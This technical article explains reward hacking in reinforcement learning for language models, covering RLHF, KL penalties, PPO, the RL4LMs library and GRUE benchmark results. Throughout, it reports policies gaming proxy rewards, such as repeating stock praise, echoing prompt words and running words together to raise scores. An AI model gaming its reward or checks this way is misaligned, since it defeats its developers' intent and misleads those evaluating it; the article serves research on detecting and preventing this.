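# Reward hacking in language tasks: what reinforcement learning libraries and benchmarks have shown

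## What is reward hacking in a language model?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system raises its reward without achieving what its designers meant the reward to measure. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and the training algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it reinforces high-scoring actions even when they do not serve the designers' purpose.

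In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a well-known case of reward hacking by an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) pointed out that the points for targets had changed which strategy was optimal, so even a perfect learner would have gone in circles.

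Language models can exploit rewards in a similar way. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022) used RL4LMs, their open library, to train a language model to continue the opening of a film review as favourably as it could. A second model, a sentiment classifier, scored the result for positivity. When they removed the term that kept the language model near its starting point, the model produced phrases such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review had been about.

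### From demonstrations to a reward

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that turns a situation (the text so far) into probabilities over actions (the possible next tokens).

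The simplest way to adapt such a model to a task is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are human-written examples of good output. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the demonstration before token $t$. In other words, it makes each token that the human wrote more probable. For the film reviews, the demonstrations are real positive reviews. The method has no place for the judgement that one continuation is better than another, and the model's own attempts play no part in it.

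Preference data supplies that judgement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2020) began with a model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. For each post they gathered several summaries, including the original human-written one and others generated by the initial and current policies. They showed people pairs of these summaries and asked which was better. They used the answers to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single score.

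The usual loss for this step rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full. It assumes that each text has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If $y_c$ is the text that the judge chose, $y_r$ the one the judge rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score, then the predicted probability of the judge's choice is

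$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

When the two texts have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen text leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen text's score relative to the other's, with the strongest adjustments where the reward model has the order wrong.

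The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 8 has no meaning by itself. The comparisons also determine scores only for the kind of text that people compared. For other text the reward model has to extrapolate, and during training a policy can start to produce text very different from what the judges read.

In the last stage, the policy receives prompts, writes outputs and gets a score for each, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The usual algorithm is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which limits the size of each update. Reinforcement learning is suitable because the score applies to a whole text and provides no gradient for each token. The full sequence of stages is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert, this method became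 standard with InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 with roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

The score can also come from labels or a formula instead of comparisons. The film-review classifier learned from reviews labeled positive or negative, and other tasks use a formula that counts words shared with a reference text. Training uses all these scores in the same way, and a policy can hack any of them.

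### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. The gold reward is a separate, more trusted score that researchers keep out of training and use to judge the result. For the film reviews, the proxy is the classifier's estimate of positivity, and a sensible gold reward would be readers' ratings of whether the text is a favourable continuation of that particular review. These ratings would be a better guide than the classifier but still imperfect, since hurried readers can misjudge a text.

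In overoptimisation, the proxy reward and the gold reward tend to rise together at first, because a continuation that the classifier scores higher is usually also a more favourable review. Past some point the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward levels off or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy may do just as well on new prompts. The classifier would give "I highly recommend this movie" a high score after any review, so testing on held-out prompts with the same classifier would not expose the problem, but using a different measure would.

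Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), a theoretical paper, proves a limit on how far careful reward design can prevent it. The paper calls a pair of reward functions unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. Over all policies that choose their actions by probability, as language models do, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank every policy identically. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for restricted sets of policies. The theorem covers what some possible policy could do, so it takes experiments to find out whether a particular training run, starting from a particular model, ever arrives at such a policy.

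### Failures that look alike

Bad text at the end of a training run can have several causes, and not all of them are reward hacking.

A learned reward can give high scores to bad text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue story passages, using a learned sentiment score as the reward. In one version, nothing kept the model's output close to ordinary language, and one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The sentiment model gave output of this sort a mean score of about +8.0, though few readers would call it happy or even coherent. The text was unlike anything the sentiment model was built to score.

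A reward can also measure one quality accurately but leave out another. The classifier correctly scores "I highly recommend this movie to all!" as positive, but the score doesn't reflect whether the sentence belongs after the review it follows. The reward in the boat race had the same problem, even though the game counted the targets correctly. More labelled reviews would make the classifier more accurate but would not fix this omission. The designer has to add the missing quality to the reward or constrain the policy in some other way.

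Some training runs fail to raise the reward at all. Sifa and colleagues found that dropout, which is routinely used to switch off random parts of a network during training, often made the training loss diverge. The output of such a run may be as broken as Ziegler's, but it doesn't score well, and the fix is to change the algorithm. They also found a more misleading case, mainly in machine translation. When tokens were sampled differently in training and testing, the policy earned high rewards in training but scored poorly on metrics afterwards. This looks like reward hacking, but it was caused by the mismatch in sampling.

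The first step in telling these apart is to check whether the proxy reward rose. If it never rose, there was no hacking. If it rose and the sampling procedure stayed the same, the next step is to ask a person the question the scorer answers, which here is whether the text is positive. If the person says no, the scorer misclassified the text. If the person says yes but the text is useless as a continuation, the reward omits something that makes a continuation useful. Real outputs can show both faults, as when a policy repeats praise until the text is ungrammatical.

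Lambert considers it an open research question which faults cause the failures seen in chat models. The candidates he lists include reward models that cannot fit people's preferences, reward models that overfit their data, and errors in optimising the policy. An omission can persist without any of these faults if nobody asked the judges about the missing quality.

### Perplexity, KL divergence and the penalised reward

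Perplexity is one of two quantities researchers use to detect a policy drifting into odd text. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model. To calculate it, one averages the log probabilities of the tokens, reverses the sign and exponentiates. A perplexity of 32 means that the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among 32 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but stock phrases are also easy to predict, and repeated phrases are even easier. Low perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a text has anything to do with its prompt.

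Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two models with each other, where perplexity compares a text with a model. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability on outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. In RLHF, $P$ is the policy and $Q$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so practitioners estimate the divergence from tokens that the policy samples.

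That estimate turns into a deduction from the reward. At step $t$, with $s_t$ the text so far and $a_t$ the sampled token, the penalised reward is

$$\hat{R}_t = R_t - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

Here $R_t$ is the task reward, which for most text tasks is zero until the last token, $\pi_0$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Say the policy gives the token "recommend" a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.05. The logarithms differ by 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the policy loses 0.23 of reward for that token. (The equation printed by Sifa and colleagues has the two logarithms in the opposite order. Taken literally, that would pay the policy for drifting; the form above is the standard one.)

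What the penalty does to the outcome becomes clearer from the policy that would maximise the penalised reward. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies his book, shows that this ideal policy is the reference model with each completion reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The outcome depends heavily on $\beta$. In an invented example, a fitting continuation earns a reward of 0.60, a stock recommendation earns 0.95, and the reference model considers the fitting continuation a hundred times more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the stock recommendation's relative likelihood rises by a factor of about 33, so the fitting continuation is still three times more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor is about 1,100, and the stock recommendation becomes eleven times more likely, even though the flawed reward function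 hasn't changed. The penalty grows in proportion to how unusual the reference model finds a text, regardless of whether the text suits a film review, so it protects only against hacks that the reference model finds unusual.

This formula became standard, but Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for models that use tools, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty. He links the penalty's shrinking role to the use of rewards that a program can verify, which he considers much less prone to overoptimisation than learned reward models.

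### Why the question was open in 2022

In 2022 it was still unclear whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble for text. Critics had found it much less stable than supervised training, possibly because there are so many choices. GPT-2 selects each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, far more actions than most reinforcement learning algorithms were designed to handle, and a continuation of 48 tokens can take roughly $10^{225}$ forms. The rewards were also a concern. Automatic metrics built on neural networks agreed with human judgement better than the older word-counting ones and took little compute, but Sifa and colleagues warned that it was easy to find nonsense that these metrics rated highly.

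Researchers also had few ways to check each other's claims. The successes in summarisation and instruction-following came from separate projects, and the data behind InstructGPT was not public, so researchers could not compare the results directly. Open implementations and shared benchmarks were scarce. A research group with a fixed budget had no good way to find out whether to spend it on reinforcement learning or on more demonstrations, and no common set of tasks for measuring how often the reward rose without the output improving.

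## How does a library turn a text task into a reinforcement learning experiment?

To run reinforcement learning on a text task, a researcher needs a dataset of prompts and reference texts, and software that defines what counts as an action, when a score arrives, how the score changes the model, and what to record. RL4LMs, the library that Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues released in 2022, handles each of these definitions in a separate component. It uses language models from HuggingFace, whose software gives models such as GPT-2 and T5 a common interface, and learning algorithms adapted from stable-baselines3, a general reinforcement learning library. Their first release covered 6 tasks, 16 metrics and rewards, and 4 algorithms: PPO, the older methods A2C and TRPO, and NLPO, their own variant of PPO.

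In the Allen Institute for AI's *RL4LMs*, one configuration file describes a whole experiment. According to the README, the file has a block each for the dataset, the tokenizer, the reward function, the environment, the algorithm and the evaluation schedule. The library's summarisation example trains T5 on news articles with ROUGE-1 as the reward, a formula that counts the single words a summary shares with a reference summary. To train on a different reward, the researcher edits only the reward function block.

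### Writing as a series of decisions

The environment treats text generation as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next situation depends only on the current situation and the current choice. An episode begins when the software draws an example from the dataset. The state is the prompt $x_0,\dots,x_m$ followed by whatever the policy has written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The software then appends that token:

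$$s_{t+1} = (x_0,\dots,x_m,\,a_0,\dots,a_t).$$

The environment is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the policy sampling tokens. An episode ends when the policy produces an end-of-text token or reaches the length limit.

At every step, the software calls the reward function with the new token, the text before and after that token is added, and a flag that shows whether the episode is over. The README's template for a custom reward returns a score when the episode ends and zero at every other step, though a researcher could write one that gives a score at each token. The function can also use the prompt and the reference text.

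RL4LMs episodes end after a single reply. In a conversation or a text game, the state also includes the other party's responses, which the policy does not control. LMRL Gym, a benchmark from 2023, covers multi-turn tasks such as Twenty Questions, where an early question may not prove useful until several turns later.

### One film-review run

For the film-review task, Ramamurthy and colleagues used 25,000 reviews for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing. The software cuts each review to at most 64 tokens and gives it to the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. GPT-2 generates exactly 48 more tokens, sampling each from the 50 most likely. DistilBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier on labelled reviews, then scores how positive the text is. A frozen copy of GPT-2 supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.

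At this point there are 48 choices and one score, and the algorithm has to work out which choices deserve the credit. It uses a value network, a second copy of GPT-2 whose new final layer outputs a single number: the reward it expects from the current state onwards. Leaving aside the discount, a factor that shrinks later rewards (the paper's table of settings gives 0.99, its discussion 0.95), the surprise at each token is

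$$\delta_t = \hat R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the penalised reward and $V$ the value network's estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.55 before the policy writes "superb" and 0.70 after it, and the penalty at that token is negligible. Then $\delta_t$ is 0.15, because the word made a high score look more likely. The advantage of a token adds up the surprises from that point on, with later ones counting for less:

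$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \lambda = 0.95.$$

A positive advantage means the text turned out better than the value network predicted when the policy chose the token. The value network learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

The software collects 1,280 steps, makes five passes over them in batches of 64 to update both networks, then discards them and collects more. The run stops at 64,000 steps, after 50 rounds. If a step is one token, as the environment's definition implies, each round uses about 27 continuations and the whole run about 1,300. The policy can therefore learn to raise its sentiment score from a small fraction of the available reviews.

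### The PPO objective

Within each round, PPO adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it starts at 1 and changes during training. $\hat A_t$ is the advantage, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all tokens in the batch. The clip function limits the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, which is 0.8 to 1.2 for the film-review setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$.

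In the earlier example, "superb" has an advantage of 0.15 and an original probability of 0.10. Raising its probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.12, where the ratio is 1.2. Above that, the clipped term and the minimum both stay at 0.18, so raising the probability further in this round doesn't increase the objective. For a token with the same original probability but a negative advantage, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.08.

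The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. For example, changes to other tokens may have made a token with a negative advantage more likely, raising its ratio to 1.5. The unclipped term is then lower than the clipped one, so the minimum selects it and training still pushes the probability back down.

Clipping limits the incentive to change the policy within one round, but the policy can still drift far from the original model over many rounds because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is replaced each time. For example, fifty successive increases of 20 percent multiply a probability by about 9,100, which would raise a token's probability from 0.01 percent to about 91 percent. The KL penalty is meant to limit this slower drift by always comparing the policy with the original model.

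### Five kinds of reward

Ramamurthy and colleagues grouped the scores available in RL4LMs into five kinds.

| Kind of reward | Examples | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | ROUGE, BLEU, SacreBLEU, METEOR | Words and phrases in common with a reference text |
| Model-based similarity | BERTScore, BLEURT | Closeness in meaning to the reference, as a neural network measures it |
| Task-specific | CIDEr and SPICE for captions, PARENT for descriptions of tables, SummaCZS for summaries | Meeting one task's requirements, such as agreement between a summary and its article |
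| Diversity and fluency | Perplexity, entropy, share of distinct word sequences | Predictable or varied wording, whatever the content |
| Learned preference | Classifiers trained on human judgements | Resemblance to text that people preferred |

Each kind of reward can be exploited in a different way. If the reference is "Paris is the capital of France", then "Paris is not the capital of France" contains every word of it and gets a nearly perfect overlap score. A list of random words scores very well on diversity, and endless repetition of a phrase scores well on perplexity. SummaCZS checks a summary against its source, but a policy could score well by copying one trivial sentence from the article. When the reward is a learned preference, exploits are hard to predict because nobody wrote down the scoring rule.

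RL4LMs also includes two artificial rewards, which the Allen Institute for AI recommends for quick tests of an algorithm. One rewards the model for writing numbers in increasing order, and the other for writing dates. Both make correct output easy to recognize at a glance. If training fails on these tasks, the problem is probably in the algorithm or its settings, because the rewards are fairly unambiguous.

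### Changing one part at a time

The same functions can serve as rewards during training and as metrics during evaluation. The README's summarisation example trains only on ROUGE-1, but after every ten rounds the software scores summaries of validation articles with METEOR, ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and diversity measures. A researcher might then repeat the run with METEOR as the reward, keeping the starting model, articles, algorithm and evaluation the same. If the ROUGE-trained policy gained on ROUGE-1 but fell below its starting point on BERTScore, while the METEOR-trained policy improved on both, the researcher could attribute the difference to the choice of reward. Published results from separate projects would rarely support that conclusion, because the projects would also differ in model, data and code.

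An experiment can also keep the reward fixed and remove a constraint. The stock film recommendations came from an experiment that removed only the KL penalty and kept the classifier and GPT-2 the same.

Several things can spoil the comparison. In the standard film-review run, the classifier that supplies the reward also supplies the headline task score, which leaves perplexity and human readers to reveal its mistakes. Another difficulty is that the KL coefficient $\beta$ does not stay fixed. The software compares the measured divergence with a target and adjusts the coefficient:

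$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.2\,e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right).$$

The coefficient can change by at most 4 percent at each adjustment, but a reward that moves the policy further from its starting point will lead to a heavier penalty over time. Two runs with identical configuration files can therefore end with different penalties, so a careful comparison includes the divergence each run reached.

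The README's example samples from the 50 most likely tokens in training, but in evaluation it samples from the whole vocabulary at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. Mismatched sampling alone can produce high training rewards and poor test scores, so a researcher should also align the sampling settings before attributing such a gap to reward hacking. The software saves the policy's validation outputs at intervals, so a person can read what the policy was writing when training rewards and test scores diverged.

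### How implementation details alter results

Two programs can implement the same algorithm and still give different results. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarisation experiment from scratch and documented more than 20 implementation choices that research papers often leave out. They trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds per size and one learning rate throughout. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model above the human-written references nearly 80 percent of the time.

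Some choices concern how a summary ends. Huang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons using only its output at the end-of-text token, so its output at any other token has no defined meaning. In one example, the output was −1.83 at the word "alone", 0.24 at the question mark after it, and 0.65 at the end token. A program that read the score two tokens early would have given a negative reward instead of a positive one. A summary that runs into the length limit has no end token, so they gave every such summary a fixed score of −1.

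Libraries differ on this point. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the company's TRL library, describes a corresponding option that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward model's output. An unfinished summary keeps its original score minus this penalty, so it can still be rewarded if that score is high enough.

Padding can cause a similar problem. Programs fill short texts up to a common length with padding tokens, which supervised training ignores. Many programs use the end-of-text token as padding. Huang and colleagues point out that training then ignores the real endings too, so the model never learns to stop and its summaries run on. Someone looking only at the outputs might conclude that the policy had learned to exploit a reward for length, even though the fault came from supervised fine-tuning.

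Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, an optional step that divides the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. With whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries and GPT-3.5 chose them less often. The difference largely disappeared among summaries of similar length, so a few lines of code had changed the headline result mostly by changing length. GPT-3.5 also chose the PPO models' summaries more often as they got longer, and Huang and colleagues could not tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased toward length. But PPO did better than supervised fine-tuning alone at every length, so length does not explain the whole gain.

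The most direct evidence on reward hacking came from comparing random seeds. In two of the 1-billion-parameter runs, the KL divergence rose to around 50 and 85. These runs earned a higher penalised reward than the others, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20 percent of the time. One policy ran its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". With $\beta$ at 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward, but higher scores from the reward model more than offset this. All four seeds used the same code and settings, although each seed also produced its own reward model. A researcher who ran each condition only once could easily have blamed such a collapse on whatever else had changed.

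Sometimes the policy exploits the software around the reward. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, an early report on TRL, mentions that PPO exploited the text-generation rules built into HuggingFace's library. Plots comparing the policy's token probabilities with the original model's helped the developers investigate.

### What later libraries changed

RL4LMs was built for models that fit easily on research hardware. *OpenRL* (2023) reported training 17 percent faster than RL4LMs on dialogue, with better scores. Larger models, however, needed a different design. PPO for a chat model may keep a policy, a value network, a reference model and a reward model in memory at the same time. It also alternates between generating text and updating parameters, and these two steps suit different hardware arrangements.

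*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) divides models and data across many processors. *OpenRLHF* (2024) combines Ray, which schedules work across machines, with vLLM for fast text generation and DeepSpeed for training. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the veRL library, uses one central controller to direct the overall sequence and separate controllers to run each model. It also rearranges the policy between generating text and training without keeping a duplicate copy in memory.

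The table draws on these papers, project documentation, and the comparison in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Hugging Face maintains TRL, and parts of the comparison are its own judgement. The dates for the two older libraries come from the automated software indexes PT-Edge and Ecosyste.ms.

| Library | Scale | Reinforcement learning algorithms | Signs of maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL4LMs | Policies of 117 and 220 million parameters in its main experiments | PPO, NLPO, A2C, TRPO | Last code change in March 2024 |
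| trlX | 70 billion parameters and above | PPO, and ILQL, which learns from a fixed dataset | No code change for over two years by June 2026 |
| OpenRLHF | Above 70 billion | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | New release in March 2026 |
| veRL | Tested at 671 billion | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO and others | New release in March 2026 |
| TRL | Several machines, with less support for the largest models | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Version 1.0 in March 2026, 1.9.0 by July |

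TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL were active in 2026, while development of RL4LMs and trlX had stopped. RL4LMs remains useful for rerunning the 2022 experiments, but someone starting a new study would have more support with one of the active libraries.

The algorithms changed as well. Hugging Face describes a move from PPO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. It then describes a move to methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), often used with a program that checks answers in mathematics or code. TRL 1.0 includes more than 75 training methods, with GRPO and DPO classed as stable and PPO moved to the experimental section.

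GRPO does without the value network. As Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets out, the policy writes a group of completions for each prompt, and every token in completion $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r$ holds the scores of the whole group. Only the ranking and spacing within the group count. If one completion in a group finds an exploit, it stands out and training reinforces it strongly. Once all of them use the exploit, the scores barely differ and the signal fades, leaving the policy where it is.

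Writing a reward has become easier too. The RL4LMs reward template is a class tied to the token-level environment, whereas TRL accepts an ordinary function that takes completions and returns numbers. Hugging Face's example function counts the distinct characters in each completion, so a policy could score well by printing the alphabet. trlX takes either a reward function or a dataset with rewards attached, and OpenRLHF can combine several reward models.

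These libraries record much more about training than about whether the output has improved. Under PPO, TRL logs the reward model's score, the penalty, the penalised reward, the number of end tokens and two separate divergences, one from the reference model and one between successive policies. Hugging Face tells users that the penalised reward should keep rising if training works as intended. TRL's PPO code is based on work by Huang and colleagues, who found two collapsed runs that would have passed this test. To validate the code, Hugging Face used GPT-4o mini as an outside judge. It preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for the fine-tuned model that PPO training started from.

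According to Hugging Face, TRL's GRPO trainer logs each reward function separately, along with the average completion length and the spread of rewards. Researchers can therefore see when one reward falls behind a rising average. But the trainer logs divergence from the reference model only when the KL coefficient is above zero, so researchers who drop the penalty also lose the usual measure of drift.

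Hugging Face's plans for TRL include automatic warnings when a policy drifts or over-optimises the program that checks its answers. The three sample warnings concern unused memory, rewards that have stopped varying, and updates that are too large. None would detect a policy that earns high scores with bad text. To detect this, the library would need a second score that the policy is not training on, which the researcher still has to choose.

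## How did the GRUE benchmark look for reward hacking, and where did it find it?

Sifa and colleagues released the GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation) benchmark with RL4LMs. Each task includes metrics that the policy does not train on, so researchers can check whether output improves as reward rises. Sifa and colleagues looked for reward hacking by training on one metric at a time and scoring the results on all of them.

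### Tasks and metrics

The paper's main table lists seven tasks, but its abstract and the project page, Allen Institute for AI's *GRUE (General Reinforced-language Understanding Evaluation)*, give the number as six. All seven use existing datasets. The last column of the table below gives Sifa and colleagues' answer for each task to the question "Easily reward hackable?"

| Task | Dataset | Task metrics | Naturalness metric | Easily hackable? |
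|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a film review positively | IMDB | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Yes |
| Write a sentence using given words | CommonGen | CIDEr, two ROUGE and two BLEU scores, METEOR, coverage | SPICE | Yes |
| Summarise a news article | CNN/Daily Mail | SummaCZS, four ROUGE scores, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore | No |
| Describe highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table | ToTTo | SacreBLEU, PARENT | BLEURT | No |
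| Translate English into German | WMT-16 | TER, chrF, four ROUGE scores, METEOR, SacreBLEU, BLEU | BERTScore | No |
| Answer a question about a story | NarrativeQA | Five ROUGE scores, METEOR, BLEU, SacreBLEU | BERTScore | No |
| Reply in a casual conversation | DailyDialog | METEOR, intent classifier | BERTScore | No |

Coverage is the percentage of the given words that appear in the sentence. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, and chrF counts shared character sequences.

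Task metrics measure whether the output accomplishes the task. Naturalness metrics are meant to measure fluency and readability, but only perplexity does this without a reference text. SPICE, BERTScore and BLEURT compare the output with a human-written reference, much as the task metrics do.

Sifa and colleagues compared five ways of training: supervised fine-tuning, PPO, NLPO (which masks unlikely tokens during training), and each of PPO and NLPO after a warm start of supervised fine-tuning on the task. They also scored the models before any of this training. They used GPT-2 for film reviews and T5 for the other tasks.

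The design amounts to filling in a grid. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy trained on metric $i$, $\pi_0$ the model before reinforcement learning, and $M_j(\pi)$ a policy's average score on metric $j$. Each cell of the grid is a change:

$$\Delta_{ij} = M_j(\pi_i) - M_j(\pi_0).$$

The sign is reversed for metrics such as perplexity, where lower is better. Reward hacking would typically appear as a positive $\Delta_{ii}$ in a row that is otherwise mostly negative. If the whole row is positive, either the output improved or every metric has the same weakness.

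Sifa and colleagues also collected human ratings for five of the tasks, leaving out translation and story questions. Three crowdworkers rated each sample on a five-point scale, once for how well it did the task and once for how well it was written. The researchers recruited them through a qualifying round on film reviews, which 56 people passed.

### Film reviews without the penalty

The film reviews gave the clearest result. Sifa and colleagues trained PPO with and without the KL penalty, using five random seeds for each. The automatic scores below come from validation reviews, and the ratings come from 100 continuations of test reviews per model.

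| Measure | Untrained GPT-2 | PPO with penalty | PPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score (the reward) | 0.489 | 0.602 | 0.838 |
| Perplexity | 32.2 | 33.8 | 41.9 |
| Distinct word pairs, as a share of all pairs | 0.294 | 0.278 | 0.197 |
| Word pairs that occur only once | 47,620 | 45,158 | 31,181 |
| Human rating: sentiment | 3.10 | 3.58 | 4.36 |
| Human rating: coherence | 3.60 | 3.46 | 3.16 |

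Without the penalty, the reward rose much further, while perplexity and both measures of variety got worse. NLPO followed the same pattern, reaching a sentiment score of 0.858 and a perplexity of 41.4.

The human ratings suggest that the reward was at fault more because it left out coherence than because it misjudged sentiment. Raters also found the unpenalised text far more positive, so the classifier had not mistaken nonsense for praise. Removing the penalty made the gain over untrained GPT-2 about 3.1 times as large in the classifier's score and about 2.6 times as large in the raters' sentiment score. However, raters marked the unpenalised text down by 0.30 points for coherence (p = 0.035).

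The drop in coherence is modest compared with the gap between the penalised policy and human writing. Real continuations scored 4.13 for coherence, 0.67 points above the penalised policy. Raters agreed only weakly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.20 for the two PPO models. The result comes from averaging 300 ratings per model, and any single judgement is weak evidence.

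Printed samples illustrate the scores. One prompt praises the bleak realism of *Shame*, Ingmar Bergman's film about war. The unpenalised PPO policy continued with "Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" and repeated it with different star ratings. After a prompt about a wife who disappears, it wrote about a heart-warming Christmas film.

Policies trained with the penalty also produced some stock praise. Penalised PPO ended its continuation about *Shame* with "buy this DVD!!!", and penalised NLPO wrote "A must see. Highly recommend. Highly recommend!" about a performance by Al Pacino. These examples come from only three prompts, but they suggest that the penalty made stock praise less common without eliminating it.

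Perplexity alone would have been a poor way to detect reward hacking. In another experiment, Sifa and colleagues kept the penalty but set the discount factor to 1, so that early tokens received full credit for the final score. PPO's perplexity rose to 41.0, almost as high as without the penalty, but its sentiment score rose only from 0.605 at their usual discount to 0.651. They describe this as reward hacking together with unstable training. Instability seems the better description, because the gain in reward was smaller than the standard deviation across seeds (0.05) and the share of distinct word pairs did not fall, so the text had not become more repetitive.

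Perplexity is also biased towards the penalised policies, because GPT-2 both computes the perplexity and serves as the reference model for the KL penalty. The penalty therefore discourages text that would score badly on this naturalness metric. The supervised model, which had no such penalty, had a higher perplexity than penalised PPO (35.5 against 33.8), but raters found the two about equally coherent.

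### Writing a sentence from a list of words

In CommonGen, the model receives a few words and must write a sensible sentence that uses all of them. A prompt might be "generate a sentence with: apron cut hat kitchen sausage". The reference sentences also contain those words, so a reward based on word overlap with them gives considerable credit for repeating the prompt.

Suppose the reference is "The man in the hat and apron cut the sausage in the kitchen", which has 13 words. The bare list of five words matches five of them. Its precision (the share of its own words that match) is 5/5 and its recall (the share of the reference's words that it covers) is 5/13. ROUGE-1, which combines the two, comes to

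$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.385}{1 + 0.385} \approx 0.56,$$

although the list is not a sentence. For comparison, the supervised model averaged 0.503 on ROUGE-1 over the validation prompts.

In Sifa and colleagues' first experiments, policies that started from untrained T5 repeated words from the prompt to raise their reward. The researchers then subtracted 1 from the final reward when word sequences from the prompt reappeared in the output. All their published results without a warm start include this penalty, which warm-started policies didn't need.

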